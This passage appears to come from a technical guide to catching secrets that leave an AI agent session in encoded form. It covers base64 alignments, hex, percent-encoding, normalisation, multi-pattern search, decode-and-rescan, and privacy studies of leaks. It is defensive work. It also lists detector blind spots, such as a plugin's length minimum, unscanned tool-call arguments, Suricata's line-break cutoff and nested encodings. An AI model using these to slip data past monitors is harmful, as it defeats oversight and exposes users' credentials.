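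YARA produces the three strings automatically when the user adds the `base64` modifier after a search string. The modifier also accepts a custom alphabet of 64 characters. In YARA-X's tests, "foobar" becomes `Zm9vYmFy` in the standard alphabet and `Xk7tWkDw` in one that begins with `./`. A defender can prepare strings for a rearranged alphabet only if they know the order of its characters.

The modifier searches only for the encoded strings, so a rule for passwords needs a separate entry for the plain password. VirusTotal supports the modifier only for values of at least three bytes. It also cannot be combined with the modifier that ignores letter case.

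Some software, especially on Windows, stores text as two bytes per character. For English text, the second byte is zero. *Searching for Content in Base-64 Strings* gives the example of PowerShell, the Windows command language, which can take a whole command in base64. If an agent ran such a command with the example password in it, the password alone would contribute these 24 bytes, shown in hex:

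`51 00 7a 00 37 00 2d 00 4c 00 6d 00 34 00 2d 00 58 00 70 00 39 00 21 00`

At alignment 0, the bytes of the two-byte text become `UQB6ADcALQBMAG0ANAAtAFgAcAA5ACEA`. The zero bytes produce the many As, and a search for `UXo3LUxtNC1YcDkh` would not find this string. The list therefore needs three more strings for two-byte text. Some systems put the zero byte before the character instead of after it. Leaving the final zero out of the calculation covers both orders, because the 23 bytes from `51` to `21` appear in each. The three strings then have 30 characters each.

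YARA can combine base64 with two-byte text in two orders, which are easy to confuse. With `wide` and `base64` together, it adds zero bytes to the value and then encodes the result, which is the PowerShell case. With `base64wide`, it encodes the value first and then adds the zero bytes, as happens when a program saves ordinary base64 in a two-byte text file. An agent check that converts such a file to ordinary text before searching does not need separate strings for it. VirusTotal warns that `wide` only inserts zeros, so it does not work for non-English characters. Software that builds its own list should use a real two-byte encoder.

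Public code contains enough encoded credentials to make this work useful in practice. Access keys for Amazon's cloud start with `AKIA`, which becomes `QUtJQ` in base64. Truffle Security's *Secret scanning encoded and archived data* reports that a GitHub search for those five characters returned over 4,000 results. Most were not valid keys, but the company, which makes the scanner TruffleHog, says that plenty were live. `QUtJQ` matches only keys at alignment 0, such as a key encoded by itself. If a whole configuration file is encoded, the prefix could also appear as `FLSU` or `BS0lB`, so the search probably missed some keys.

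### Percent-encoding

Some characters, such as the question mark that begins a query, have special meanings in web addresses. To include such a character as data, percent-encoding replaces it with a percent sign and the two hex digits of its byte, so an exclamation mark becomes `%21`.

Under RFC 3986, the current standard for web addresses, 66 characters never need percent-encoding: the English letters, the digits, and `-`, `.`, `_` and `~`. The exclamation mark is a reserved character, which a program must encode if it would otherwise be mistaken for part of the address's structure. An older rule, which *URI safe characters* quotes, allowed programs to leave it unencoded.

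JavaScript's `encodeURIComponent` leaves the exclamation mark unchanged, whereas Python's `quote` turns it into `%21`, as does the encoder documented in adorsys' *Encoding decoding*. The same password can leave a session as `Qz7-Lm4-Xp9!` or `Qz7-Lm4-Xp9%21`, depending on which language the agent's tool uses.

A list could hold both of these, but a program may encode any character, even one that does not need it. The letter A can be written as `%41`, which SEONIO, a guide for website owners, describes as discouraged but possible. Each of the twelve characters can therefore appear as itself or as a code, which gives at least 2¹² = 4,096 spellings. The exact number is higher because letters in the hex codes can be upper or lower case. Five of the example's characters have a letter in their code, as z does in `%7a` and `%7A`, so each has three spellings. The other seven have two, which makes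 the total 3⁵ × 2⁷ = 31,104. A twenty-character password has over a million spellings.

The check should therefore decode percent-encoding instead of listing its forms. It replaces every percent sign followed by two hex digits with the corresponding byte, then searches the result for the plain password. All 31,104 spellings decode to the same twelve characters. Web forms also encode a space as a plus sign, so if a value contains a space or a plus sign, the check should search one copy of the text with the plus signs kept and another with them changed to spaces.

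The check needs to fully decode a copy of the web address, so that the request itself does not change. Ordinary software for normalizing addresses is not a substitute, because a tool that follows RFC 3986 may leave `%21`, the code for `!`, as it is. The standard, in the copy on SuikaWiki, treats two addresses as different if one has a reserved character where the other has its percent-encoded form.

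HTML and JSON, a common format for structured data, also allow a code for any character. The letter Q can appear as `&#81;` in HTML and as `\u0051` in JSON. Decoding is the right approach for these too.

### What build servers register

According to GitHub's guide for its self-hosted edition, the GitHub Actions runner automatically tries to mask secrets in build logs, including both exact copies and "common encodings of the values, such as Base64".

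GitHub's wording does not make clear whether the runner covers all three alignments, or which other encodings count as common. If the runner registered only the form for alignment 0, it would mask a secret encoded alone but could miss one encoded as part of a longer text. In newer documentation, GitHub warns that masking "is not guaranteed" because there are many ways to transform a value.

A team that relies on this masking can test it safely by storing the made-up password as a secret and using it in a test job that prints the three encoded logins for `admin`, `app` and `root`, along with the hex and reversed forms. The runner did not mask any form that is still readable in the log.

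Microsoft has a similar service, Azure Pipelines. The release notes for version 4.251.0 of its agent, the program that runs its jobs, list base64 masking as a new feature. Fanning's *Use Microsoft.Security.Utilities.Core package for the 'new' secret masker*, a later change to the agent, shows that other code can give the masker literal values, patterns, and "value encoders", which are functions that produce an encoded form of a value. Comments in the code warn developers not to log a value while registering it, and the program records only where the value came from.

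An agent's watch list can use the same design. Developers define the encoding rules once, and the software applies all of them to each value it registers, including a token that first appears mid-session, so nobody has to remember which forms a new secret needs.

### Forms, lengths and number of patterns

The example value needs nine search strings, so a watch list of fifty similar values would have 450.

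| Form | String for the example value | Length for n bytes | Length for the example | Patterns per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | `Qz7-Lm4-Xp9!` | n | 12 | 1 |
| Reversed | `!9pX-4mL-7zQ` | n | 12 | 1 |
| Hex, ignoring letter case | `517a372d4c6d342d58703921` | 2n | 24 | 1 |
| Base64, alignment 0 | `UXo3LUxtNC1YcDkh` | floor(8n/6) | 16 | 1, or 2 if the URL-safe form differs |
| Base64, alignment 1 | `F6Ny1MbTQtWHA5I` | floor((8n−4)/6) | 15 | 1, or 2 if the URL-safe form differs |
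| Base64, alignment 2 | `RejctTG00LVhwOS` | floor((8n−2)/6) | 15 | 1, or 2 if the URL-safe form differs |
| Base64 of two-byte text | `UQB6ADcALQBMAG0ANAAtAFgAcAA5AC` at alignment 0 | The base64 formulas above, with 2n−1 in place of n for English text | 30 at each alignment | 3, or up to 6 with URL-safe forms |
| Percent-encoding | Any of 31,104 spellings | n to 3n | 12 to 36 | None: decode, then search for the plain value |

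## Handling separators, line breaks and inexact copies

A search string matches only if the outbound text contains it character for character, so ordinary formatting changes often prevent a match. An agent that copies `Qz7-Lm4-Xp9!` into a message may write `Qz7 Lm4 Xp9!`. A search for the original then finds nothing, though a reader could easily restore the hyphens. The usual remedy is to search normalised text, a copy of the outbound text from which the software has removed separators, line breaks and similar variation.

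### How formatting breaks a match

Long base64 text often runs over several lines. Josefsson writes that MIME, the standard for email attachments, limits base64 lines to 76 characters, and that the older PEM format uses 64. Programs must not add line breaks unless the format they are writing calls for them, a rule Josefsson keeps in an October 2025 draft revision.

A line of 76 characters represents 57 bytes, so the example value can begin at any of 57 places in it. At 11 of those places, the line break falls inside the search string. A check that doesn't account for line breaks would miss the password about 19% of the time in a long encoded file. It would still pass a test in which the password came early in a short file.

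Hex printed in pairs, as in `51:7a:37:2d:4c:6d:34:2d:58:70:39:21`, never matches a search for `517a372d4c6d342d58703921`.

JSON software can also hide an encoded secret from a search by replacing some of its characters with codes called escapes. Microsoft's *How to customize character encoding with System.Text.Json* explains that the company's JSON software by default escapes every character outside ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and common punctuation, and some within it, such as `&` and `<`. A comment in *UserSecretsJsonOptions.cs*, a source file from the .NET project Aspire, gives `\u002B` as the escape for a plus sign, and the file selects a more relaxed setting so that secrets keep their plus signs. Base64 also uses the plus sign, so the default setting can cause a search for a base64 string to miss it.

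Nobody can reliably predict which characters a program will escape. One of Microsoft's examples escapes only the last three letters of a five-letter Cyrillic word. Part of the list of characters that .NET always escapes has changed in every release.

Web pages and word processors use invisible characters, such as zero-width spaces and soft hyphens, to mark where a long word may break. A password containing one can look normal on screen, but an exact search will miss it.

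### The order of normalisation

Working on a copy of the outbound text, the software should take these steps in order:

1. Undo the escapes, including JSON, HTML and percent codes.
2. Convert different Unicode spellings of the same character to one form.
3. Remove a stated set of separators from the text, and the same set from the registered value.
4. Throughout, record which original characters produced each character of the copy.

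The software should undo escapes before it strips separators, because an escape can hide a separator. Inside a JSON string, a line break appears as a backslash and the letter n, so wrapped base64 might appear as `UXo3LUxt\nNC1YcDkh`. If the software strips whitespace first, it finds no whitespace to remove. If it strips the backslash as punctuation, the n remains and looks like part of the base64.

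Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, often has several ways to write the same text. For example, é can be one character or an e followed by a separate accent. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four standard forms, of which NFC and NFKC matter most here. NFC converts both versions of é to the single character. NFKC does the same and also replaces variants such as full-width letters and no-break spaces with their ordinary equivalents.

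The Unicode Consortium warns against applying NFKC blindly because it erases distinctions that can carry meaning, such as the one between i⁹ and i9. That is a good reason not to normalize the original document, but the loss matters much less in a copy used only for searching.

ASCII text is the same in all four Unicode normalization forms, so this step never changes `Qz7-Lm4-Xp9!` itself. NFKC does not remove zero-width spaces or soft hyphens, so the separator set must include them. It also does not unify look-alike letters from different alphabets, such as the Latin and Cyrillic a, so a check needs a separate table for these. Chauhan and Revankar include such look-alikes in their test suite.

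Removing an invisible character can leave a letter next to its combining accent, so the software should repeat Unicode normalisation after removing separators. It should also do so after joining pieces of text, because two normalised strings can form one that is not normalised.

### Two worked examples and the position map

Suppose the agent writes `The key is Qz7 Lm4 Xp9!` and the separator set includes spaces and hyphens. Removing the separators turns the text into `ThekeyisQz7Lm4Xp9!` and the registered value into `Qz7Lm4Xp9!`, which matches characters 9 to 18 of the stripped text. In the original text, the password occupies characters 12 to 23.

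If the software blanked out characters 9 to 18 of the original, it would delete `is Qz7 Lm4` and leave ` Xp9!` in the message. The position map prevents this by storing, for each character in the copy, the start and end of the original text that produced it. Both positions are necessary because a single hyphen may have come from the six characters `\u002d`.

In the hex example, removing the eleven colons gives `517a372d4c6d342d58703921`, which is already on the list. The two `2d` pairs are the password's own hyphens in encoded form, so removing hyphens from the outbound text does not affect them. If a program drops the hyphens before it encodes the password, the hex becomes `517a374c6d3458703921`, and neither search string matches. To catch this case, the list can also include encoded forms of the stripped value, or the software can decode the text and then normalise the result.

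One separator set does not suit every form, because URL-safe base64 can contain hyphens and underscores. Josefsson notes that some older search tools treat `+` and `/` as breaks between words, which would cut an encoded password into pieces. It is safer to keep a separate normalised copy for each family of search strings:

| Search strings | Characters to remove | Letter case |
|---|---|---|
| Plain and reversed | Whitespace, invisible characters, hyphens and any other separators in the value | Keep |
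| Hex | Whitespace, invisible characters, colons, hyphens | Convert to lower case |
| Base64 | Whitespace, invisible characters | Keep |

### Why base64 has to keep its letter case

Converting hex to lower case loses no information, but converting base64 does, because capital and small letters encode different bits. `NC1Y` decodes to `4-X`, while `NC1y` decodes to `4-r`, so a check that ignored case would confuse the example value with `Qz7-Lm4-rp9!`. The example's base64 form has fourteen letters, so 2¹⁴ = 16,384 different values would match the same search string.

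Ignoring case in base64 would also miss a password that someone had typed in capitals before encoding it. The second part of *Detecting encoded base64 content* shows why, using the word "powershell". The encoded text starts with `c` for a small p and `U` for a capital P, which are different letters. The word can be capitalized in 1,024 ways, but each position in the encoded text has at most two possible characters, so a pattern that starts `[cU][GE]9[3X]` and continues in the same way matches them all. This is useful for commands that work in any letter case. Most passwords stop working when their case changes, so a watch list seldom needs such patterns.

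### Unrelated neighbours that join up

Removing separators can create a match that was not in the text. This is unlikely for the example value, which is long and irregular, but more likely for a short number. If the watch list contains the six-digit code `204817`, removing colons turns the time 20:48:17 into that code. A log with one line per second would then trigger a false alarm every evening.

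Limiting how many characters can be removed inside each match reduces this problem. The timestamp has two colons, so a limit of one rejects it and still catches `204 817`. However, the check would then miss the code written as `20 48 17`.

The right limit depends on the value and its form. The example value contains two hyphens, so a plain copy needs a limit of at least two. Colon-separated hex needs eleven, one fewer than the number of bytes. A short base64 string should span at most one line break, which is two characters in Windows files. Long random values can have looser limits.

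### Patterns that allow for separators

A defender can search for encoded secrets without changing the text by using a regular expression that tolerates separators. Regular expressions are a notation for describing sets of strings, in which `[ \t\r\n]*` matches any number of spaces, tabs, carriage returns and line feeds. *Quickie* (Stevens, 2023) includes a script that encodes a word in base64 and inserts this expression between all the characters. For the example value, the pattern would begin `U[ \t\r\n]*X[ \t\r\n]*o`.

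The script drops the last letter of its test word, "ActiveMime", so that the remaining nine letters fill three complete base64 groups. It produces patterns for alignment 0 only, so anyone using it to check for passwords would have to extend it to the other two alignments.

These patterns can be slow. YARA, which Stevens wrote them for, first looks for a short fixed string and tries the full expression only where it finds one. Because the patterns allow whitespace after every character, their longest fixed string is a single letter. The script therefore adds 21 patterns that each begin with three fixed characters. As written, those 21 miss a copy with exactly one whitespace character after the first letter, so only the slow general pattern catches such a copy.

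Scanning speed also depends on the text. Alvarez (2025) describes a file with a very large base64 string on which YARA-X evaluated an expression about a hundred times as often as the older YARA. YARA-X's method of choosing fixed strings is usually better. Outbound text with encoded attachments could cause similar slowdowns.

Tolerant patterns report positions in the original text, so they need no map back to it, and each can have its own limit on separators. But they don't undo escapes or unify Unicode, and a list of 450 search strings would need 450 patterns. They also join neighbouring text, since a pattern that allows colons between digits will match the timestamp. For an agent check, normalising once then running an ordinary search is simpler. Tolerant patterns make more sense in a tool such as YARA, where the defender controls the patterns but not how the tool prepares the text.

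### Inexact copies and document leaks

Normalisation does not help when a copy has a wrong or missing character, or when only part of the value leaves the session. Researchers studied inexact copies well before today's AI agents, mainly to stop employees from sending out confidential documents.

Many document-leak tools of that period compared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive characters or words. The text `abcdefg` has five 3-grams: `abc`, `bcd`, `cde`, `def` and `efg`. A tool that only counts shared n-grams ignores their order, so a harmless file containing `efg`, `cde` and `abc` in scattered places would appear to contain three-fifths of the original.

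*Fast Detection of Transformed Data Leaks* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) uses sequence alignment to take order into account. Alignment pairs up the items of two sequences from left to right and may skip items in either one. It adds points for a match and subtracts them for a mismatch or a skipped item. The software fills in a table of best scores, calculating each from three neighbouring entries, which correspond to pairing the next two items, skipping the one in the first sequence, or skipping the one in the second. A score never falls below zero, so a good match can begin anywhere in the text.

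If each match adds one point and each error subtracts one, `Qz7-Lm5-Xp9!` scores 10 against the example value, with eleven matches and one mismatch. Dividing by the perfect score of 12 gives a similarity of 0.83. The researchers' system aligned hashed 3-grams instead of single characters and raised an alarm when the similarity passed a threshold.

Aligning every n-gram of a large document with heavy network traffic would take too long, so the system samples both. It slides a window of 100 n-grams along the text and keeps those with the ten smallest hashes in each window. The choice depends only on nearby text, so a copied passage yields nearly the same sample wherever it appears. If the sampled n-grams on either side of a gap match, the system treats those in the gap as probable matches too.

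The researchers treated 50 emails from the Enron collection as sensitive and used another 950 as harmless text. They published the sensitive emails through WordPress, which replaced every space with a plus sign. Alignment caught all of these leaks, with a 0.8% false positive rate on the harmless emails. The baseline, which counted shared 8-grams, caught 63.8% with 8.9% false positives.

A harder test randomised one byte in every eight. Alignment still caught over 80%, and the baseline caught none. The comparison favoured alignment, which used 3-grams while the baseline used 8-grams. If the changed bytes are evenly spaced, every run of eight contains one, so the baseline could not have found a match. The tests show that alignment tolerates frequent small changes, but not how much of its lead came from using shorter n-grams.

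The system processed over 400 megabits per second on a graphics card when it sampled about 3% of the n-grams, but only 23 megabits per second at the 12% rate used in the main accuracy tests. The researchers designed it for accidental leaks and say it is not meant to catch malicious ones.

*Content-based data leakage detection using extended fingerprinting* (Shapira, Shapira and Shabtai, 2013) addresses rewording with k-skip-n-grams, which are groups of n words taken in order with up to k words skipped between them. The software sorts each group alphabetically, so that changes in word order matter less, and stores its hash. It also discards any group that appears in a non-confidential document, to avoid alarms about standard phrases.

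Their example rewrites the sentence "Barack Obama invites Netanyahu for White House visit" by adding several words and moving "visit". The two versions have no ordinary 3-grams in common, but they share three if a 3-gram may skip one word.

The researchers tested the method on 6,102 Reuters articles, treating 310 about international trade as confidential, and on 3,036 book passages that people had reworded. They measured accuracy as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen leak scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless document. AUC is 1 for a perfect method and 0.5 for guessing.

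| What the leak contained | Ordinary n-grams | Skip-gram method |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a known article, with every third word replaced by a synonym | 0.991 | 0.9999 |
| Part of a new article on the confidential topic | 0.842 | 0.963 |
| A book passage reworded by a person | 0.923 | 0.986 |

In the first test, the method scored almost as well with no skips, so discarding common phrases accounts for nearly all of that gain. Skips helped more with human rewording, but the best setting allowed six skips and processed text about eight times more slowly than ordinary n-grams. These are the best results from about 3,000 combinations of settings per test, so an organisation choosing its settings in advance should expect somewhat worse results.

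Neither method suits short keys, which contain too little text to compare. The example value, `Qz7-Lm4-Xp9!`, has only ten character 3-grams, and sampling at 12% would keep about one of them. The shortest leak that Shu and colleagues tested was 32 bytes long, more than twice the length of the example. Shapira and colleagues compared words, and the example has three at most, which would form a single 3-gram that one wrong character would change.

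Inexact copies of keys are also less useful to a thief. A contract with every eighth word changed still reveals most of its contents, but a password with one wrong character doesn't work until someone corrects it. Correcting it might not take long. If the thief knew that one of the twelve characters was wrong, they would need at most 12 × 93 = 1,116 guesses, assuming ordinary keyboard characters. A check can catch every copy with one wrong character, without alignment, by searching for `Qz7-Lm` and `4-Xp9!` separately, because the error can affect only one half.

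## Searching for stored forms or decoding the text first

A check can find an encoded secret in two ways, each of which catches leaks that the other misses. Stored-form search encodes the secret in advance and looks for the resulting strings in outbound text. Decode-and-rescan decodes every part of the outbound text that might be encoded, then looks for the secret in the results.

### Finding hundreds of strings in one pass

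Stored-form search does most of its work before anything leaves the session:

1. When a value joins the watch list, the software computes its encoded forms.
2. It adds these strings to a search structure that covers every value on the list.
3. When text is about to leave, it runs the normalised text through that structure.
4. For each match, it reports the value's identifier, the encoded form and the position in the original text.

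Fifty values like `Qz7-Lm4-Xp9!` have 450 search strings. Searching a 100,000-character message for them one at a time could mean reading 45 million characters. The Aho–Corasick algorithm, which Alfred Aho and Margaret Corasick published in 1975, finds them all in a single pass.

Suppose the patterns are `key`, `eye` and `ye`. The software first arranges them in a trie, a tree in which each step away from the root adds one character. Each point in the tree represents the string spelled out on the path from the root, and patterns that begin with the same characters share the start of their path.

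The software then gives each point a fallback link, which it follows when the next character of the text does not continue the current path. The link goes to the longest ending of the current characters that also begins a pattern. For `key`, the candidates are `ey` and `y`. The link goes to `ey` because the pattern `eye` begins with those characters.

This is what happens when the program reads the word `keyed`:

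| Character | Move | New point | Patterns found |
|---|---|---|---|
| k | Step from the root | `k` | |
| e | Step | `ke` | |
| y | Step | `key` | `key` |
| e | No step from `key`, so fall back to `ey`, then step | `eye` | `eye`, `ye` |
| d | No step from `eye`, `ye` or `e`, so fall back to the root | root | |

The program reports `ye` along with `eye` because the fallback link from `eye` leads to `ye`. If it didn't check fallback links for matches, it would miss short patterns inside longer ones.

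The program never rereads earlier text. Each character takes it at most one step deeper into the tree, and each fallback takes it at least one step back towards the root, so there can't be more fallbacks than characters. However many patterns are on the list, a message of 100,000 characters needs at most 200,000 moves, plus the work of reporting matches. A check that keeps separate normalised copies for plain, hex and base64 strings needs a tree and a pass for each copy.

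The nine strings for the example value total 184 characters, so fifty such values need at most 9,200 points besides the roots. Adding a value can change existing links, and the simplest response is to rebuild the tries. Rebuilding should take milliseconds at this size, so it hardly delays the tool result that contained the value.

### Decoding the outbound text

Decode-and-rescan does its work when the text is about to leave:

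1. Search the text for the registered values.
2. Find every part that might be an encoding, such as a long run of base64 characters.
3. Decode each part by every rule that its characters allow.
4. Normalise each result and start again from step 1, stopping when nothing remains to decode or after a fixed number of rounds.

Repeated decoding handles nested encodings, in which a program applies one encoding to the output of another. Encoding the example password twice in base64 gives `VVhvM0xVeHROQzFZY0RraA==`. Decoding this once gives `UXo3LUxtNC1YcDkh`, and decoding it again gives the password.

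Nesting also happens by accident. When a program puts one web address inside another, it may percent-encode the inner address a second time. An exclamation mark becomes `%21` and then `%2521`, because the second encoding replaces the percent sign with `%25`.

A string's characters don't always show which encoding produced it. For example, the hex string `517a372d4c6d342d58703921` contains only characters that are also in the base64 alphabet. Decoding it as base64 succeeds but gives 18 meaningless bytes, so the software has to try hex as well.

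Finding where an encoding starts can also be difficult. In the web address path `/api/UXo3LUxtNC1YcDkh`, the slashes and the letters `api` are also base64 characters, so the whole path forms a single run of 21 characters. A strict decoder would reject it because valid base64 text can't have that length. Decoding from the second character works because base64 is decoded in groups of four, so `api/` forms one group and the encoded password starts the next. The software should try each of the first four characters of a run as a starting point. Stored-form search avoids this problem because the path contains `UXo3LUxtNC1YcDkh` regardless of what comes before it.

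These extra attempts seldom lead to much more decoding. A wrong guess usually produces bytes that look random, and only 64 of the 256 possible byte values are base64 characters. The chance that 15 random bytes in a row are all base64 characters is 1 in 4¹⁵, or about one in a billion.

### How quickly stored forms multiply

Stored-form search can handle nesting only by storing the nested forms. Suppose a check supports seven single-step encodings and stores every combination up to three layers deep. Each value then has one plain form, 7 forms with one layer, 49 with two and 343 with three:

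1 + 7 + 49 + 343 = 400

Fifty values would need 20,000 strings. A few of these are duplicates, since reversing a value twice restores it and percent-encoding a hex string normally changes nothing. But base64 has three alignments and so counts as three rules, bringing the total to nine. That gives 1 + 9 + 81 + 729 = 820 strings per value, or 41,000 for fifty values.

Aho–Corasick can still search for 20,000 strings in one pass, but it needs a much larger trie, which could have a million nodes if the strings averaged 50 characters. That might take tens of megabytes in a compact layout, or about a gigabyte if each node has a four-byte entry for every possible next byte. The software would also have to rebuild the trie whenever a tool returned a new secret. Even 20,000 strings would not cover every form, because the example value alone has 31,104 percent-encoded spellings before any nesting.

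The order of the steps matters as well. Combining reversal and base64 on the example value gives two unrelated strings:

| Steps | Result |
|---|---|
| Reverse, then encode in base64 | `ITlwWC00bUwtN3pR` |
| Encode in base64, then reverse | `hkDcY1CNtxUL3oXU` |

Decoding `ITlwWC00bUwtN3pR` gives `!9pX-4mL-7zQ`, the reversed password, which is already on the list. Decoding `hkDcY1CNtxUL3oXU` gives unreadable bytes that begin `86 40 dc` in hex. The software would have to reverse that string before decoding it, but nothing in the string indicates that it is reversed.

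Reversing all the text in every round would at least double the work. Storing a reversed copy of each search string takes less. For the example value, this adds only seven strings to the existing nine, because the plain and reversed passwords are both already on the list. The list then contains `hkDcY1CNtxUL3oXU` itself.

### What each method misses

Stored-form search works better for hashes, because nobody can decode a hash but the software can compute the hash of a registered value and store it. This matters most for personal data, since the hash of a long random password is of little use to a thief. *I Know What You Bought Last Summer* (2025), a study of data leaks from online shops, points out that a company with its own list of email addresses can hash them and identify a customer whose hashed address matches. A watch list that covers email addresses should therefore include their hashes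 under common algorithms.

For compressed files, decoding first works better than searching for stored forms. Compression replaces repeated text with short references, so the bytes that represent a password depend on the rest of the file. Nobody can prepare a search string for those bytes without knowing the file's other contents, but software that recognises the format can decompress the file and search the result for the password.

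| | Stored-form search | Decode-and-rescan |
|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Memory, and rebuilding when the list changes | Time spent on each outbound item |
| Each extra layer of encoding | Multiplies the number of new strings by the number of rules | Needs one more round |
| Secrets that nobody registered | Finds only encoded prefixes of known key formats | Can pass decoded text to a pattern matcher |
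| Hash of a registered value | Finds it if the hash is on the list | Misses it |
| Compressed file | Misses most secrets inside | Finds them if it can decompress the format |
| Typical failure | A form is missing from the list | The software overlooks a run, decodes it from the wrong character or reaches a limit |

### Ten years of practice in web privacy

Privacy researchers have used both methods for years to find out which companies receive data people type into websites. They enter an invented email address or password, record the browser's traffic and search it for copies. This works for the same reason a watch list does, because they know the exact value in advance.

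In *I never signed up for this!* (2018), Englehardt, Han and Narayanan applied this to marketing emails. Their software signed up for mailing lists with a different address for each site and received 12,618 emails from 902 senders. It then opened the emails in a simulated mail program and examined each email's requests for images and other content.

To recognise a disguised address, one study first computed a set of candidates by applying hashes and encodings repeatedly, up to three layers deep. It then decoded each piece of a requested web address up to three times and checked whether any result was in the set. Because decoding can remove three layers and the set covers three more, the method can in principle recognise six layers if the outer three are reversible. With seven possible hashes and encodings, storing every form up to six layers deep would take 137,257 strings per value.

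The researchers supported 24 hashes and 10 encodings. Storing every combination of these, up to three layers deep, would give 40,495 candidates for a single address. In a preliminary test, they found no case in which anyone had encoded an address before hashing it, so they left out those combinations.

About 29% of the emails leaked the recipient's address to at least one outside company. Almost all the leaks that Englehardt and colleagues identified were simple:

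| Form of the address | Senders that leaked it, out of 902 |
|---|---|
| MD5 hash | 100 |
| Plain text | 77 |
| SHA-256 hash | 69 |
| SHA-1 hash | 64 |
| Percent-encoded | 6 |
| Each of three kinds of double hash | 1 |

The researchers concluded that companies were not using these forms to hide the collection, and some even named the hash function in the web address. The findings suggest that ordinary software rarely nests encodings, although the detector could not count forms it did not support. They are weak evidence about attackers, who have a reason to avoid filters. The attacker in the tj-actions case used two layers of encoding to do so.

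A later study found some of those forms. In *Leaky Forms*, Senol, Acar and colleagues (2022) typed email addresses and passwords into web forms on popular sites without submitting them. They found 52 websites where session-replay scripts, which record visitors' actions for the site's owner, had incidentally collected passwords.

The later detector is based on the 2018 method but also searches directly for encoded forms anywhere in the traffic. The older method splits traffic at characters such as `=` and `&`, then compares whole pieces, so it could miss a value inside a longer piece. For example, the encoded login `YXBwOlF6Ny1MbTQtWHA5IQ==` decodes to `app:Qz7-Lm4-Xp9!`, which contains the password `Qz7-Lm4-Xp9!` but doesn't match it exactly. An agent check should likewise search within decoded text instead of comparing whole strings.

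The researchers could also discover missed leaks independently of the detector, because some companies sent marketing emails to the invented addresses even though the detector had seen no leak to them. The researchers read those companies' scripts and found a cipher that swapped letters according to a fixed table, a compression format their software did not support and a hash with a fixed extra input. They added all three to the detector, since its original rules could not have found these leaks.

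Torres, Willi and Shinde (2023), in *Is Your Wallet Snitching On You?*, used the same approach, also to three layers, to search for cryptocurrency wallet addresses. An earlier study had found 25 leaks on 66 financial websites, but it examined only GET requests, which carry data in the web address. On the same websites, Torres and colleagues found 2,164 leaks, of which 2,131 were in request bodies, cookies or WebSocket messages (sent over a connection that stays open). Two websites accounted for 1,335 of the leaks, so the total exaggerates how widespread they were. A detector that read only web addresses would still have missed nearly all of them, even if it decoded perfectly.

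Munir, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Every Keystroke You Make*, searched for more kinds of compression than the 2018 email study did. They studied event listeners, pieces of code that run when a visitor does something such as pressing a key. Their sample covered 15,000 websites, and on at least 3.18% of them a script intercepted typing and sent it to another company before the visitor submitted anything. Their search included:

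- hashes and checksums, including MD5, several versions of SHA, MurmurHash3, CRC32 and Adler-32;
- base16 (another name for hex), base32, base58, base64, percent-encoding, HTML codes, binary strings and ROT13, which moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet;
- six kinds of compression, including gzip, Brotli and LZ-string;
- combinations such as gzip followed by base64.

Even with this list, Munir and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound, because a script could use a hash with an extra input or a different method. An agent check has the same limitation, so finding nothing means only that no registered value left in a form it supports on a channel it reads.

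### How current tools approach the problem

The build-server tools that mask registered secrets search for stored forms, as does YARA when it searches for base64. Other security tools decode the text first, often without being given a specific secret to find.

IBM's Encoded Exfil Detector plugin checks text that passes between an agent and its tools. According to Criveti's *Encoded Exfil Detector Plugin*, it finds segments that look like base64, hex or percent-encoding and decodes them. It then scores each result on randomness, share of printable characters and context. Depending on the settings, the plugin blocks the text or replaces the suspicious segment.

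The plugin does not need a watch list, so it can flag a secret that nobody registered, but it has to rely on what the text looks like. The sample settings ignore encoded segments shorter than 24 characters, so they would skip the example value's 16-character base64 form. The login for `admin` is exactly 24 characters long in base64, so the plugin would examine it. A team could lower the minimum, but the plugin would then examine many more harmless strings.

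The plugin also checks only prompt arguments and tool outputs, according to Criveti. It therefore does not cover the arguments of tool calls.

GitHub's secret scanning, which searches code repositories for leaked credentials, supports base64 for some types of key. GitHub's *About secret scanning patterns* lists this support for Amazon access keys, GitHub's personal access tokens and Anthropic's ordinary API keys, but not for Anthropic's admin keys or Docker's personal access tokens. A team that relies on the service should therefore check the list for each type of key it uses.

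The service uses AI to detect generic passwords, but GitHub lists no base64 support for them. A separate pattern recognises the header of a Basic authentication request, so it might catch an encoded login by the header around it. Organisations have to turn on that pattern.

Suricata, the network-traffic inspector, decodes only where a rule specifies. An example rule in Suricata's *Base64 keywords* finds the word "somestring" in a web address, skips one character, decodes what follows and looks for "test" in the result. This is efficient when a known program always puts its data in the same place. But an agent can put a password anywhere in a message, so a rule with a fixed position would miss most copies.

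By default, Suricata stops decoding at the first character outside the base64 alphabet. A line break in wrapped base64 would therefore end the decoding early, and Suricata could miss a password after the break.

### A combined check and its limits

The best approach for an agent session is to store the single-layer encoded forms of each value, along with a reversed copy of every string, and search the full outbound text for them. This quickly catches the most common encodings and also finds encoded fragments surrounded by other text, which a decoder can mishandle.

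The software should then decode the text for up to three rounds and search each result for every stored form, including the encoded ones. Because the list already covers one layer, this catches most combinations of four layers. The doubly encoded `VVhvM0xVeHROQzFZY0RraA==` needs only one round, since decoding it once gives a string on the list. Each layer of percent codes needs its own round, because the list has no strings for them. The software can also send decoded text to a pattern matcher to look for keys that nobody registered.

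Decoding needs firm limits, because one outbound item could otherwise occupy the check for minutes. The main danger is compression, since a megabyte of gzip data can expand to about a gigabyte. These are reasonable settings to start with:

| Limit | Starting value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of decoding | 3 | The email and wallet studies used the same depth |
| Shortest base64 run to decode | The shortest base64 search string on the list | For the example value, this is 15 characters |
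| Decoded text per outbound item | 10 megabytes in total | A separate limit on each segment would allow many segments to add up |
| Expansion of compressed data | 100 times the original size | Ordinary text rarely compresses this far |
| Decoding time per outbound item | 1 second | The agent has to wait for the result |

The size and time limits are rough judgements, so a team should test them on its own traffic. The software has to enforce the size limits while it decompresses, because checking afterwards would be too late. It is better to search for very short values using the stored forms. For example, a six-digit code can have a base64 search string of only seven characters, and decoding every run that long would include many ordinary words.

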